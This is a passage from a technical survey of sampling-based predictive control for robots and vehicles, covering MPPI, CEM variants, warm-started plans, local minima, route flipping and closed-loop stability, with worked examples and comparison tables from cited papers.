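A gradient describes how a cost changes in the immediate neighborhood of a point, so a method that follows one is local by construction. Okada and Taniguchi (2017), in *Acceleration of Gradient-based Path Integral Method*, had already treated repeated path-integral updates as gradient descent and borrowed techniques for speeding them up. The connection is now exact. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that MPPI takes a gradient step on a quantity called the free energy:

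F(μ) = −λ log( average of exp(−J(V)/λ) over V drawn from the proposal centered on μ )

The free energy scores a plan μ by the costs of the whole cloud of candidates around it, with the cheap candidates counting most. The standard MPPI update with unlimited samples is

new μ = μ − (Σ/λ) ∇F(μ)

The matrix Σ/λ is a preconditioner that lengthens the step in directions where the planner samples widely. For the quadratic cost above, F is the same quadratic with its curvature divided by 1 + s, and the resulting step is κ times the gap.

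The smoothed cost F has a gradient even where the true cost J jumps, because averaging over a Gaussian distribution smooths out the jumps. The weighted average of the samples estimates this gradient. The planner therefore descends F rather than J, and the lowest point of F can differ from that of J.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, every update lowers F if the exploration is wide enough. A sufficient condition is that the smallest variance in Σ exceeds D²/12, where D is the greatest distance between two permitted plans. For one action between −1 and 1, this means a standard deviation above about 0.58. For the race car's 200 numbers, each with the same range, it means one above about 8.2, roughly four times the width of that range. Practical planners explore far less widely, so the proof doesn't cover them.

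A second paper by the same group removes the difficulty. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization*, show that MPPI is also a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a statistical model when some of the data is hidden. The construction pretends that someone has observed a success but not the plan that led to it. A plan V succeeds with probability exp(−(J(V) − J\*)/λ), where J\* is the lowest possible cost. EM then alternates two steps:

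1. Given the current proposal, work out which plans probably led to the success. This reweights the proposal by exp(−J/λ).
2. Refit the proposal to the reweighted plans. For a Gaussian with fixed covariance, this moves its mean to their weighted average.

These are the two halves of an MPPI update. EM never lowers the log-likelihood, which here is the log probability of success under the proposal. This equals −F/λ plus a constant, so an exact MPPI update never raises F, no matter how narrow the exploration is. The proof requires the cost to grow without bound as actions get larger, which a penalty on effort ensures. With K samples, the guarantee holds only approximately, and the error shrinks like 1/√K.

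EM converges to stationary points, where the gradient of F is zero, but such a point need not be the best plan. Wang and colleagues also give the speed of convergence near a stationary point. For MPPI, each update multiplies the distance to that point by the ratio of the variance of the reweighted samples to the variance of the proposal. In the quadratic case, this ratio is 1/(1 + s), or 1 − κ.

The ratio also shows how repeated updates can steer the plan around the tree. A plan that heads straight for the trunk can be a stationary point, because the good candidates on the left and right average out to it. But if those candidates lie more than one standard deviation to either side, the reweighted samples have a larger variance than the proposal and the ratio exceeds 1. A small deviation to either side then grows with each update until the plan passes the tree on that side. Which side it takes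 depends on chance or on where the plan started.

Both papers analyze a planner that works repeatedly on a fixed problem. Fazlyab and colleagues leave to future work the receding-horizon case, where each step has a new state and a new horizon.

### How much search lies behind one action?

An action stays in the plan for H control steps before the machine executes it. If the planner makes I inner iterations per step, it revises the action H × I times. The race car's planner makes only one iteration per step, but it still revises each action 100 times and scores 120,000 candidates in total before the car executes it.

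On a quadratic cost, later revisions affect the final action more than earlier ones. The update made j updates before the last contributes a share κ(1 − κ)ʲ to the final value. With s = 2, the last three of the 100 updates determine 96 percent of the action, compared with only 25 percent when s = 0.1. A large update weight quickly reduces the influence of earlier revisions, so a long list of revisions doesn't by itself mean that the action depends on a long search.

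Early revisions to an action matter more when the cost has several local minima. They are made while the action is still far in the future, and they can decide which side of a tree the plan passes on. Later revisions refine that route, but they can't switch the plan to the other side if it lies many standard deviations away.

### Less noise for nearer actions

Standard MPPI uses the same exploration covariance for every action in the plan, so it adds as much noise to an action the planner has already revised dozens of times as to a rough guess about the distant future. *Full-Order Sampling-Based MPC for Torque-Level Locomotion Control via Diffusion-Style Annealing* (Xue et al., 2024) presents DIAL-MPC, a planner for legged robots that reduces the noise as an action approaches execution.

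The idea of narrowing the noise in stages comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from coarse to fine. Xue and colleagues show that an MPPI update corresponds to one such stage, at a single noise level. Wide noise smooths the cost landscape, which removes minor local minima but shifts the lowest point. Narrow noise preserves the true minimum, but the result then depends heavily on the starting plan. Going from wide to narrow lets the planner first find a good region and then a good plan within it.

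Schramm, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, use the same scheme and write out the schedule:

variance = exp( −(I − i)/(β₁I) − (N − n)/(β₂N) )

The iteration counter i runs down from I to 1. Positions in the plan run from n = 0, the nearest, to n = N − 1, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the noise falls. With five positions, three iterations and β₁ = β₂ = 1, the standard deviation for the last position falls from 0.90 to 0.65 during each control step. For the nearest position, it falls from 0.61 to 0.43. An action gets 15 revisions as it moves from the last position to the nearest. Its noise rises at the start of each new control step, but to a lower level than at the start of the previous one.

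Xue and colleagues compared DIAL-MPC with MPPI at a wide and at a narrow fixed noise level, giving all three the same number of samples and iterations. For a simulated four-legged robot, the results were:

| Planner | Error in tracking a walking command | Reward for jumping between platforms | Success in climbing a tall crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, wide noise | 0.190 | 0.440 | 0.3 |
| MPPI, narrow noise | 0.230 | 0.450 | 0.2 |
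| DIAL-MPC | 0.024 | 0.885 | 0.9 |

The two MPPI versions perform about equally badly, which suggests that no fixed noise level would have done nearly as well as varying the noise. CMA-ES, which learns its covariance from the samples, does no better than MPPI on any of the three tasks. The comparison varies the noise across both iterations and the horizon, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

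DIAL-MPC uses 2,048 to 4,096 samples per batch on a graphics processor. Schramm and colleagues controlled a real four-legged robot with about 30 samples on an ordinary processor, completing three iterations in 20 to 30 milliseconds. This was easier partly because they searched over a few control points of a spline and left the motor torques to a fast feedback controller. They also executed the best trajectory the planner had simulated, rather than an average that had not been simulated, and started the next search from that trajectory.

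### Ten standard deviations away

If a good action lies 10 standard deviations from the center of the original Gaussian, each draw by a planner that starts afresh has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ of landing at least that far out on the correct side. The planner would need about 10²³ draws to expect one such value, which would take more than 80 billion years at the race car's rate of 48,000 candidates per second.

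If predictive sampling starts from the same place with 1,000 samples per step, and the cost falls steadily all the way to the target, the planner can get there in four steps. The best of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian lies about 3.2 standard deviations out on average. The planner adopts it as its new plan and draws the next 1,000 samples around it. The plan moves to about 3.2 standard deviations from the start, then 6.5, then 9.7, and reaches 10 on the fourth step. None of the 4,000 samples was an extraordinary draw from the proposal at the time, but the planner has ended up 50 nats from the original Gaussian.

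MPPI has a similar limit on how far it can move the plan in one update. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the samples, so 1,000 samples limit the first move to about 3.2 standard deviations. The quadratic formula gives 6.7 for κ = 2/3 because it assumes unlimited samples.

The example depends on the cost falling steadily. If the cost first rises over a stretch of 5 or 6 standard deviations, the planner almost never draws a candidate beyond that rise, so predictive sampling keeps its old plan indefinitely.

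How local the search is also depends on the number of dimensions. A long plan can be wrong in many ways at once, and the noise disturbs all of its entries. Suppose the cost is the squared distance to the best plan, which again lies 10 standard deviations away. With ten numbers in the plan, the best of 1,000 candidates shortens the distance to about 7.3 standard deviations. With 200 numbers, the noise adds far more cost in other directions than any likely draw can save in the direction of the best plan, so practically every candidate is worse than the current plan and the search stalls. Reducing the noise lets the search progress again, but even if the planner keeps adjusting the noise to suit the remaining distance, it needs about 85 steps to cut that distance to a tenth. This is a strong argument for searching over a few spline points, as Howell and colleagues do.

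### A landscape that moves

Ordinary local search runs on a fixed problem until it converges, but a receding-horizon planner's problem changes after every step. Howell and colleagues argue that this changes the purpose of the search, which they call "more like surfing than mountain climbing". The planner only has to stay in the minimum's basin of attraction, the region from which downhill steps lead to it, and need not reach the minimum itself. They use this to explain why their crude planner competes with far more sophisticated ones. They also conclude that taking more than one optimization step per measurement usually makes no sense, because the problem is out of date by the time the first step is done.

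In the quadratic model, a fresh measurement is always worth more than a second update on the old one. Suppose s = 2 and the optimum drifts by d in the time it takes to compute one update. A planner that measures the state before every update trails the optimum by d on average. If it makes two updates per measurement, it ends each pair closer to the optimum, but the optimum drifts for twice as long between measurements, and the average gap grows to 1.25d.

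In one experiment, extra iterations lowered the cost, but changing the noise gave most of the same benefit in less time. Fazlyab and colleagues planned a path through obstacles for a simulated car with 1,024 samples per update. The average cost was 26.14 with one iteration, 23.98 with five and 23.85 with ten. But the runtime rose from 16.8 to 34.4 and then 47.8 seconds, and the cost doesn't account for the delay. A variant called log-MPPI, which changes the shape of the noise so that distant candidates are more common, reached 24.3 in 17.1 seconds without extra iterations. DIAL-MPC and the planner of Schramm and colleagues do iterate in real time, but they use the iterations to go from coarse to fine noise, which is unnecessary in the quadratic model because it has only one minimum.

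A second difference from ordinary local search is that a receding-horizon planner executes part of its incumbent at every step. Ordinary local search can pass through any number of poor solutions and lose only computing time, since only the final one counts. The planner can't take back an action it has executed, and that action changes the state from which it scores the next batch. If the race car needs four updates to find a swerve that lies 10 standard deviations away, it has already spent 75 milliseconds following the first three plans, which is 75 centimeters of track at 10 meters per second.

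## When does the carried plan help, and when does it mislead?

In the quadratic model of a cost with a single minimum, each MPPI update closes the same fraction κ of the gap between the plan and the new optimum, wherever the planner starts. The shifted plan is therefore a better starting point than zero whenever it lies closer to that optimum.

Suppose the plan has settled on the best action, 2, when a disturbance changes the best action to −1. The old plan is now 3 away from the optimum, while zero is only 1 away. With κ = 2/3, the warm-started planner is 1 away after its first update and 1/3 away after its second. A planner that restarts from zero at every step is 1/3 away after every update, so the warm-started planner is closer from the third update on. With κ = 0.09, it becomes closer only on the 13th update, after about a third of a second at the race car's rate.

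When the cost has a single minimum, a misleading plan does limited damage because the planner can keep reducing the cost until it reaches the optimum. The damage is greater if the machine crashes before then or if the search has become too narrow to follow the optimum when it moves. If the cost has several minima, the planner may never get from the old minimum to the best one.

### What reuse is worth in experiments

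Howell and colleagues list "a large beneficial effect" of warm starts among the general properties of predictive control, but they base this on experience, not on a comparison with a planner that starts from scratch. Williams and colleagues say that reusing the unexecuted plan is key to the race car's performance, but they also don't test a car that discards it.

In 2020, Pinneri and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reuse. Using a physics simulator with a perfect model, they tested each feature of iCEM by adding it to a standard CEM planner and by removing it from the full iCEM. Correlated noise, which makes neighboring actions in a candidate similar, had the largest effect. It lets a random candidate push in one direction for a while instead of jittering. Reusing elites and executing the best sequence found instead of the mean came next.

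Keeping the elites helped most in a task where a robot arm has to move a box to a target. The reward depends only on the distance between the box and the target, so every candidate scores the same until one happens to touch the box, and that candidate is worth keeping. Every feature helped less as the number of samples grew, and on some tasks the planner scored slightly higher with one feature removed.

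These tests isolate the effect of the elites but not of the shift, because both planners shift their mean. Pinneri and colleagues also ran the original CEM, which starts from a zero mean at every step. Comparing it with the standard planner doesn't isolate the shift either, because the standard planner also smooths its updates with a momentum term and limits its noise to the permitted actions.

The published scores compare the full iCEM with the standard planner:

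| Task | Samples per step | iCEM | Standard CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box (success rate) | 100 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| | 500 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand (success rate) | 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| | 500 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Humanoid standing up (reward) | 100 | 368,000 | 155,000 |
| | 500 | 416,000 | 164,000 |

These gaps can't be attributed to reuse alone, because iCEM also changes the noise, clips actions differently and shrinks its later batches. The smaller batches let it fit three CEM rounds into 100 samples, where the standard planner fits two. With 366 samples in the learned model PlaNet, iCEM scored 865 on a walking task and plain CEM scored 710. But each planner had also collected the training data for its own model, so a better planner may have produced a better model, and there were only three training runs per planner.

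The number of samples matters even with reuse. Walker and colleagues compared iCEM with versions that replace its random samples with evenly spread ones. Every version shifted its mean and carried over the top 30 percent of its elites. They tried 20 to 300 samples per round, with 100 runs per setting, and used iCEM with 10,000 samples as a benchmark. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, most of the versions with evenly spread samples came close to the benchmark. When an underpowered car had to climb a hill and stop at the top, none of the planners matched the benchmark, even with 300 samples.

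Sacks and colleagues' quadrotor, flying zigzags under ordinary warm-started MPPI, consistently crashed with 512 samples or fewer and performed best with 4,096. Wagener and colleagues' car got around its track with 64. Williams and colleagues suggest that cars are easier because their dynamics, though complicated, are mostly not unstable. With a highly unstable machine, most random sequences fail, so useful candidates are hard to find.

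### After a disturbance

Suppose a hole in the track throws the race car sideways. The shifted plan was computed for a different position, and nearly every candidate is that plan plus a little noise. If the plan now leads off the track, so do most of the candidates. MPPI's weights depend only on differences in cost, so it still returns an average of the lowest-cost candidates, even when those are bad.

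Williams and colleagues guard against a misleading plan by drawing fewer than one percent of the candidates around zero and the rest around the old plan. A batch of 1,200 has at most 11 of these reset samples. With the appropriate importance weights, they don't bias the average.

Eleven samples can be enough because the weights fall exponentially with cost. Leaving the importance correction aside, suppose all the reset samples cost the same and the other 1,189 all cost Δ more. The reset samples hold half of the total weight when Δ is 4.7λ. Williams and colleagues used λ = 12.5, which makes this difference just under 60, far below their penalty for leaving the track, which starts at 10,000. In normal driving, the reset samples are usually worse than the plan, so they have almost no influence.

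Coasting on zero commands is a crude recovery, but it only has to get the plan out of the bad region so that later batches can refine it.

The cost function provides a second safeguard by multiplying the penalty for being off the track by 0.9 for each step into the future. Over the two-second horizon in the experiments, the penalty falls from 10,000 to about 2. Without this decay, a strong disturbance could give almost every candidate the full penalty, leaving the planner little basis for choosing among them. The decay gives a candidate that stays on the track until the last few steps a much smaller penalty than one that leaves at once. Williams and colleagues report that a constant penalty worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the real car.

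The car was tested at a target speed of 8.5 meters per second during a drought, when hundreds of laps had left holes and loose dirt in the track. With a neural network as its vehicle model, the MPPI planner completed all of its laps in both directions. A bump once slowed the car to 1.84 meters per second, but it recovered. These runs show that the complete controller withstands disturbances, but not how much the reset samples contribute.

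Tube-MPPI and Robust MPPI protect the plan from disturbances. Tube-MPPI plans for a simulated copy of the machine that disturbances do not affect, so the old plan remains a sensible center for its samples. A feedback controller steers the real machine back toward the simulated one. Robust MPPI also builds such feedback into the sampled rollouts. Both methods therefore need a second controller that can handle the disturbances.

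Sacks and colleagues trained a network to correct the shift. During training, they varied the aircraft's mass by up to 30 percent and pushed it with a constant force in a random direction. In the hardest test, the real aircraft flew zigzags with half-turns in heading while three fans blew at it and a cardboard plate hung below it. MPPI needed 8,192 samples to avoid crashing, while the learned planner stayed in the air with 512 samples and had a 7 percent lower cost, although its training had not included such wind. But Sacks and colleagues trained a network for the update at the same time and did not test the learned shift on its own.

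Recovery doesn't always need special measures. In the software of Howell and colleagues, a simulated humanoid stands up after a hard push knocks it to the floor, even though its planner only warm-starts from the previous plan. Each planning update takes at most 20 milliseconds, so a humanoid on the floor has time for many of them, but a car heading for a barrier may have time for only a few.

### When the search has become too narrow

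CEM has an additional problem after a change because it narrows its own search. Suppose it refits its Gaussian to the best fifth of its samples, as Williams and colleagues' version does, and the cost falls steadily in one direction. With unlimited samples, each round moves the mean by 1.4 times the current standard deviation and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.47 of its previous value. The mean can therefore never move more than 2.6 times the original standard deviation, however many rounds CEM runs.

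If earlier steps have already reduced the standard deviation to 0.06, the plan can move only about 0.16 in total. If an obstacle then requires a change of 1, the plan cannot move that far, even though the cost falls all the way there. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.25, the same planner moves the plan 0.35 per round and completes the change in three rounds.

Williams and colleagues held the covariance fixed in their CEM controller. They point out that a narrow spread is desirable when a planner optimizes one trajectory offline, but on the track a good plan can turn catastrophic within a few steps. They also tried several simple rules for widening the search again, but none worked well in general.

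A planner that resets its spread at every control step, as iCEM does, can still narrow its search too soon within a step. Pinneri and colleagues found that adding the current mean to the candidates in every round made iCEM worse, presumably because the mean often became an elite and tightened the refitted Gaussian. They therefore add it only in the last round, just before the planner chooses an action. Walker and colleagues found that using the same evenly spread samples in every round could also make the search settle too early, especially with small batches, so in some versions they randomly rotate the set before each reuse.

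### Stuck on one side of a tree

A wide search can also get stuck on a poor plan. Suppose a car can pass a tree on either side, and its plan is just how far to the right of the trunk's center it will pass, measured in standard deviations of the planner's noise. The tree blocks everything between −2 and 2. The current plan passes at 3, but the route on the left scores better on the planner's objective.

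A sample can find the left route only if it lands below −2, which is five standard deviations from the plan. The probability of that is about one in 3.5 million. A planner that draws 1,200 samples per step finds the route in roughly one step out of 2,900, so its chance of finding it is 3.4 percent over 100 steps as the car approaches the tree. The true chance is lower because the sample must also bring the car back onto its course behind the tree.

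Sampling a better route once may not be enough for the controller to take it. Predictive sampling switches to the new candidate immediately if it has the lowest cost. MPPI averages that candidate with 1,199 others, and gives it half of the weight only if its cost is lower by about 7λ. Even then, the weighted average of a sample at −2 and the others near 3 is 0.5, which leads straight into the tree.

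*Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* reports an experiment in which a simulated point mass has to travel eight units to a target, with two round obstacles halfway. It can take the 0.7-unit gap between them or detour around both. Standard MPPI used 131,072 rollouts per step, far more than the race car used. At a temperature of 300, it took the gap in all 100 trials. CBO-MPPI, which used the same number of rollouts but spread them over several plans, took a detour in 94.

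However, when the researchers constructed a family of routes by hand and scored each one, the gap had a lower ordinary path cost than the detour. The detour was better only by the free energy at high temperature, which also counts how many noisy copies of a plan hit an obstacle. The two planners incurred almost identical costs, with medians of 151 and 152, but the detour left about twice as much room, with a median clearance of 0.72 against 0.35. MPPI had therefore missed a safer route that scored better on its own smoothed objective, but not one with a lower cost.

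### Ways to reach the other route

The simplest fix is to keep several plans. CBO-MPPI draws a batch of samples around each plan, called a center, and estimates its free energy. It then moves all the centers toward a weighted average that favors the better ones, and adds noise to each in proportion to its distance from that average. A center in a poor minimum therefore keeps moving as long as the others differ from it. The planner takes its action from the samples around the best single center, not from the weighted average, which could lie inside the tree. It also shifts all the centers forward for the next step.

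The same paper tests a simpler alternative, called multi-start MPPI, in which each center makes its own MPPI updates and ignores the others. These are the median costs of the completed runs:

| Task | Temperature | One center | Independent centers | CBO-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 15 | 135 | 163 | 130 |
| | 300 | 151 | 372 | 152 |
| Many obstacles | 15 | 243 | 596 | 251 |
| | 3,000 | 265 | 1,471 | 457 |
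| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 554 | 688 | 558 |
| | 10 | 757 | 744 | 562 |
| Robot arm among obstacles | 3 | 273 | 185 | 205 |
| | 300 | 694 | 333 | 289 |

For the robot arm, extra centers cut the cost by at least a quarter at both temperatures, so the single-center planner was clearly missing better motions. In the field of many obstacles, the single-center planner had the lowest cost of the three. All the planners had the same total number of rollouts per step, but those with several centers divided them among centers and rounds. The comparison therefore changes the number of plans, the size of each batch and the number of updates all at once.

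Coordination between the centers mattered more as the planning horizon grew. At the longest horizons tested, CBO-MPPI succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the two-route task, compared with 11 for independent centers. On the pendulum, the counts were 16 and 1. At short horizons, independent centers sometimes did as well or better.

A planner can also take candidates from another controller. As future work, Howell and colleagues propose rolling out a learned policy alongside the noisy copies of the plan and adopting its sequence if it scores best. They argue that this can only improve performance. In predictive sampling, an extra candidate can't worsen the best score at that step, but it doesn't guarantee a better outcome on the machine, because the model may be wrong.

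How much an added candidate helps depends on how the planner uses its samples. In the tree example, adding a policy's candidate that passes at −3 would immediately change a predictive-sampling planner's plan. It would change an MPPI planner's plan little unless its cost were lower than the other samples' costs by several λ. An MPPI planner would do better to draw a group of samples around the candidate, as Williams and colleagues do around zero.

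Their reset samples can help find the other route. Each sample from a Gaussian centered on the trunk has a 2.3 percent chance of landing to the left of the tree. With 11 samples, the chance that at least one lands there is 22 percent per step and 92 percent over ten steps. For the 1,200 samples around the plan, the chance that at least one lands there is 0.03 percent per step. Resetting works this well because the plan in this example has only one number. In a plan with 200 numbers, a random sequence around zero rarely forms a complete route around an obstacle.

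Tree search can assemble such a route from pieces. *Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (Mohamed and Liu, 2026) combines MPPI with Monte Carlo tree search. The planner picks a promising point in its tree and sets several intermediate targets, called baits, around it. MPPI then computes a short motion toward each bait, all in parallel on a graphics processor. The planner discards motions that collide or make too little progress and adds the lowest-cost remaining ones to the tree as new branches. It then passes their costs back up the tree to guide where it searches next.

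This design still uses a warm start, but applies it along the branches of the tree. Each new expansion starts from controls that earlier expansions produced, adjusted according to the effective sample size. Because the tree keeps several branches, a poor choice in one doesn't commit the whole search to it.

On four cluttered maps, each 100 meters square, the planner built trees 7 to 15 times smaller than those of three competing planners. It was also 10 to 27 times faster than the competitors that grow random trees. These comparisons show that MPPI is a good way to grow a tree, but not how often the tree gets an MPPI controller out of a trap. The planner works offline on fixed, known maps, and its trajectories are slow. For faster driving, Mohamed and Liu use a separate MPPI controller to follow the waypoints, so the tree determines the route before the local search begins.

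Restarting, as PlaNet does, removes the commitment. In the example, a fresh batch of 1,200 samples around zero contains about 27 on each side of the tree, so the planner considers both routes at every step, which creates a different problem.

### Flipping between routes

Suppose the two routes are equally good and the planner executes the best of a fresh batch at every step. The side it chooses depends on which of the roughly 54 useful samples is best, so the choice is close to a coin toss. If the car can move 5 centimeters sideways per step, always choosing the same side moves it 5 meters in 100 steps. Choosing at random at every step typically moves it only 50 centimeters, so the car may hit the tree even though every plan led safely around it.

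The flipping often stops by itself, because once the car has drifted to the left, the left route is usually shorter and the planner chooses it more often. Flipping is most likely while the difference in cost between the routes is smaller than the random variation in the cost of the best sample. More samples reduce that variation, which helps the planner settle on a route earlier.

Carrying the plan breaks the tie. After the first step, nearly all the samples lie on the chosen side, so the planner refines that route instead of choosing a side again. Williams and colleagues observed a related instability in MPPI. When the weights are so selective that they reject most samples, the solution oscillates between alternatives instead of converging. The researchers prevent this partly by moving the base distribution toward the current plan, which penalizes large changes of plan and makes the motion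 smoother.

Even when other controllers supply candidates, predictive sampling has some protection against needless switching between similar routes, because every comparison includes the old plan, which has already been refined. The same advantage can keep the planner on a worse route. Suppose the best possible plan has a cost of 10 on the left and 11 on the right. The planner has refined a plan on the right to a cost of 11.2, while a new candidate on the left is still rough and has a cost of 13. The planner therefore stays on the right, even though the best plan is on the left.

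A fairer comparison would refine the left route for a few steps before scoring it against the right. Planners with several centers can do this because they keep improving every center while the machine follows only one. But they choose which center to follow again at each step, so they can still flip between routes when two centers have similar scores. This may have contributed to the high costs of the independent centers in the field of many obstacles, although the smaller batches could also explain them. A designer can reduce flipping by requiring a new route to be better by a fixed margin before the planner switches. The margin has to be larger than the noise in the scores but small enough that the planner still switches when the old route becomes blocked.

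### Is the trap in the objective or in the sampling?

Williams and colleagues argue that the local optima in MPPI are only apparent. They say their update is globally optimal, in the information-theoretic sense, if the planner can compute the average exactly. A finite batch of samples leaves parts of the space unexplored, which "can create the appearance of 'local optimums'". If they are right, enough samples would get the planner out of any apparent local optimum.

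The example of the tree shows when this holds. Suppose the left route is cheaper by Δ, the cost is constant on each side, and the planner has unlimited samples. If the base distribution stays centered on the trunk, both routes have the same probability before costs. The cheaper one then gets more weight for any positive Δ, wherever the old plan was. (The average still runs into the tree unless Δ is more than about 2.5λ.)

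The result changes if the base distribution moves with the plan, as it does in most implementations. Centered on the old plan at 3, the distribution gives the right side a probability of 0.84 and the left side less than one in three million. The left route's cost must then be lower by about 15λ for it to get half the weight. For smaller differences, the planner stays on the right even with unlimited samples, so the update itself causes the trap. With 1,200 samples, sampling also traps the planner, because the batch almost never contains the left route, however low its cost.

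In Walker and colleagues' study, an underpowered car has to drive away from the goal to gain momentum, and sampling seems to limit its performance. The controls became rougher as the number of samples rose to about 50, then smoother as it rose further. Walker and colleagues think that with very few samples the controller misses the vigorous maneuver and settles on a gentler but worse one, while with more samples it finds the vigorous maneuver and then refines it.

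In Pinneri and colleagues' humanoid task, reward depended on more than the number of samples. The humanoid easily gets stuck in a sitting posture, from which small changes don't help it stand. Raising the standard CEM planner from 100 to 500 samples increased its reward by only 6 percent, and the scores hardly varied between runs. Another of the older CEM planners in the study reached about 379,000 with roughly 370 samples, more than twice the standard planner's reward. Both planners had the same task and reward function, so a better motion existed that the standard planner repeatedly failed to find. The difference came from the kind of candidates sampled, and strongly correlated noise was crucial for iCEM with 100 samples.

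Howell and colleagues name the short horizon as another cause. If the planner looks two seconds ahead and escaping a dead end takes five, driving toward the goal and stopping at the wall may be the best plan it can score. Exact MPC would make the same choice, so neither a restart nor a larger batch would help. The researchers suggest adding a learned estimate of the cost beyond the horizon or leaving the choice of route to a higher-level planner. Their simulated four-legged robot had a different problem: on slow computers, it often failed to climb a steep slope. Slowing the simulation gave the planner enough time to find a way up.

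A designer can tell these cases apart by writing down the missing route and scoring it in the planner's own model, over the same horizon. If the route scores worse than the current plan, the objective or the horizon needs to change. If it scores better, the designer can then start the planner from it. If the planner stays on that route, it had only failed to find it, and extra candidates or a second center should help. If the planner drifts back to the old route, the smoothed objective probably favors the old one, and a lower temperature or narrower noise is a better remedy than more samples.

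## Does a planner with a memory keep the system stable?

A controller keeps a machine stable if small deviations from the desired motion die out. In exact MPC, the action depends only on the measured state, so an engineer can check stability by tracking that state. A warm-started planner's action also depends on the plan it holds, which is part of the controller's internal state, just as the sum of past speed errors is part of a cruise control's. The plan affects how the machine moves, and the machine's new state affects the next plan. This loop can diverge even if the planner makes progress on every planning problem, so a stability analysis has to track the machine and the plan together.

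### Spreading one optimization over many steps

Control engineers first studied such loops with optimizers that use derivatives. *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky, 2019) analyzes a controller that keeps a running estimate of the best plan. At each control step, the controller measures the state, improves the estimate with a fixed number ℓ of solver iterations and executes the first action. This spreads one long optimization over many control steps, while the problem being solved keeps changing.

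The analysis tracks the error, which is the distance between the estimate and the exact solution. From one step to the next,

new error ≤ a × (old error + b × change in the machine's state)

where a is the fraction of the error that ℓ iterations leave behind and b measures how strongly the exact solution responds to a change in the state. If the exact solution moves by at most d per step, the error settles at or below ad/(1 − a), the same kind of lag as in the quadratic model of MPPI.

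The error also disturbs the machine, because the executed action differs from the exact one. This disturbance changes the machine's motion and therefore the exact solution, which adds to the error. If the effect weakens with every trip around this loop (a small-gain condition), both the error and the machine's deviation die out. More iterations make a smaller, so some finite number of iterations per step always satisfies the condition. Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove this for smooth problems, provided that exact MPC tolerates small input errors and that the solver starts close enough to the right solution. Their proof gives no practical way to calculate the number.

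The number can be as low as one. In the real-time iteration scheme, which Moritz Diehl and co-workers introduced in 2005, the controller linearizes the model around its current plan, solves the resulting quadratic problem once and acts. Engineers have used the scheme for engines, cranes, wind turbines and race cars. Liao-McPherson and colleagues simulated a sedan changing lanes at 30 meters per second in gusty wind. With one iteration per step, its path was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact controller. The computation took 0.067 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.65 seconds for the exact solution. (Even the faster time exceeded the 0.04-second control period on the laptop they used, so the simulation tested stability and not real-time speed.)

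The number of iterations needed for stability depends heavily on the controlled system and the solver. *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues, 2020) derives an explicit bound on this number for linear systems with limited inputs and gradient-based solvers. For a stable test system, 4 to 10 iterations per step were enough. For an inverted pendulum on a cart, the bound for an accelerated gradient method was around 3,000 to 4,000 iterations over much of the tested range. The bounds are conservative, but the number of iterations needed in the pendulum simulations followed the same trends.

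An unstable machine makes the solver's task harder as well as more urgent. Its predicted motion grows over the horizon, so the cost function becomes far steeper in some directions than in others, which slows the convergence of gradient methods. Rescaling the variables or shortening the horizon helps, although with a shorter horizon the exact controller stabilizes the machine from fewer starting states. A higher penalty on effort made the stable system easier to control, but beyond a certain point it made the pendulum harder to stabilize.

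Warm-started MPPI resembles a time-distributed optimizer that runs one iteration per step. On a quadratic cost, each update leaves a fraction 1 − κ of the gap between the plan and the exact solution, so κ corresponds to the solver's speed. The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so finding where MPPI fails requires calculating the behavior of the whole loop.

### The smallest possible plan

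The loop is easiest to see with a horizon of one step. Ito and colleagues do not work this example, but the calculation uses their MPPI update with unlimited samples. Suppose the machine follows

x′ = 1.2x + u

so that any deviation x grows by 20 percent per step if the controller does nothing. The cost charges x² and u² at every step. The terminal cost is the standard one for a linear system with a quadratic cost, which represents everything that happens after the horizon. With it, exact MPC applies u = −0.794x, and the deviation shrinks to 0.41 of its size at every step.

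MPPI starts from the carried action m and moves a fraction κ of the way to the exact one:

u = m + κ(−0.794x − m)

After a shift, a one-step plan contains only its tail. With a zero tail, m is always 0 and the deviation follows x′ = (1.2 − 0.794κ)x, which shrinks only if κ is above 0.2/0.794, or about 0.252.

If the planner repeats its last action instead, it remembers what it just did. The machine and the plan then evolve as a pair:

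x′ = (1.2 − 0.794κ)x + (1 − κ)m

m′ = −0.794κx + (1 − κ)m

A linear pair like this is stable only if both of its characteristic growth factors are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is 1.2(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is above 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.167. The remaining conditions for stability hold for every κ between 0 and 1. The table shows the factor by which the deviation grows or shrinks per step, averaged over the swings if the motion oscillates.

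| Update weight κ | Zero tail | Last action repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At κ = 0.2, the tail rule alone determines whether the machine is stable. With a zero tail, every update starts from zero, and the resulting correction is too weak to stabilize the machine. Repeating the last action lets weak corrections accumulate over several steps until they are strong enough. Because the accumulated correction arrives late and lasts too long, the machine overshoots and swings back and forth about once every 18 steps while the deviation slowly shrinks.

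At λ = 1, κ reaches the threshold of 0.252 when the exploration variance is about 0.057, and the threshold of 0.167 when it is about 0.034. Reducing the variance below these values to get smoother control would make the machine unstable.

### Exploration as feedback

Ito and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for plans of any length, assuming a linear machine, a perfect model, a quadratic cost, a zero tail and unlimited samples. Under these assumptions, the exact plan is a fixed matrix −F times the state, and the MPPI update can be written as

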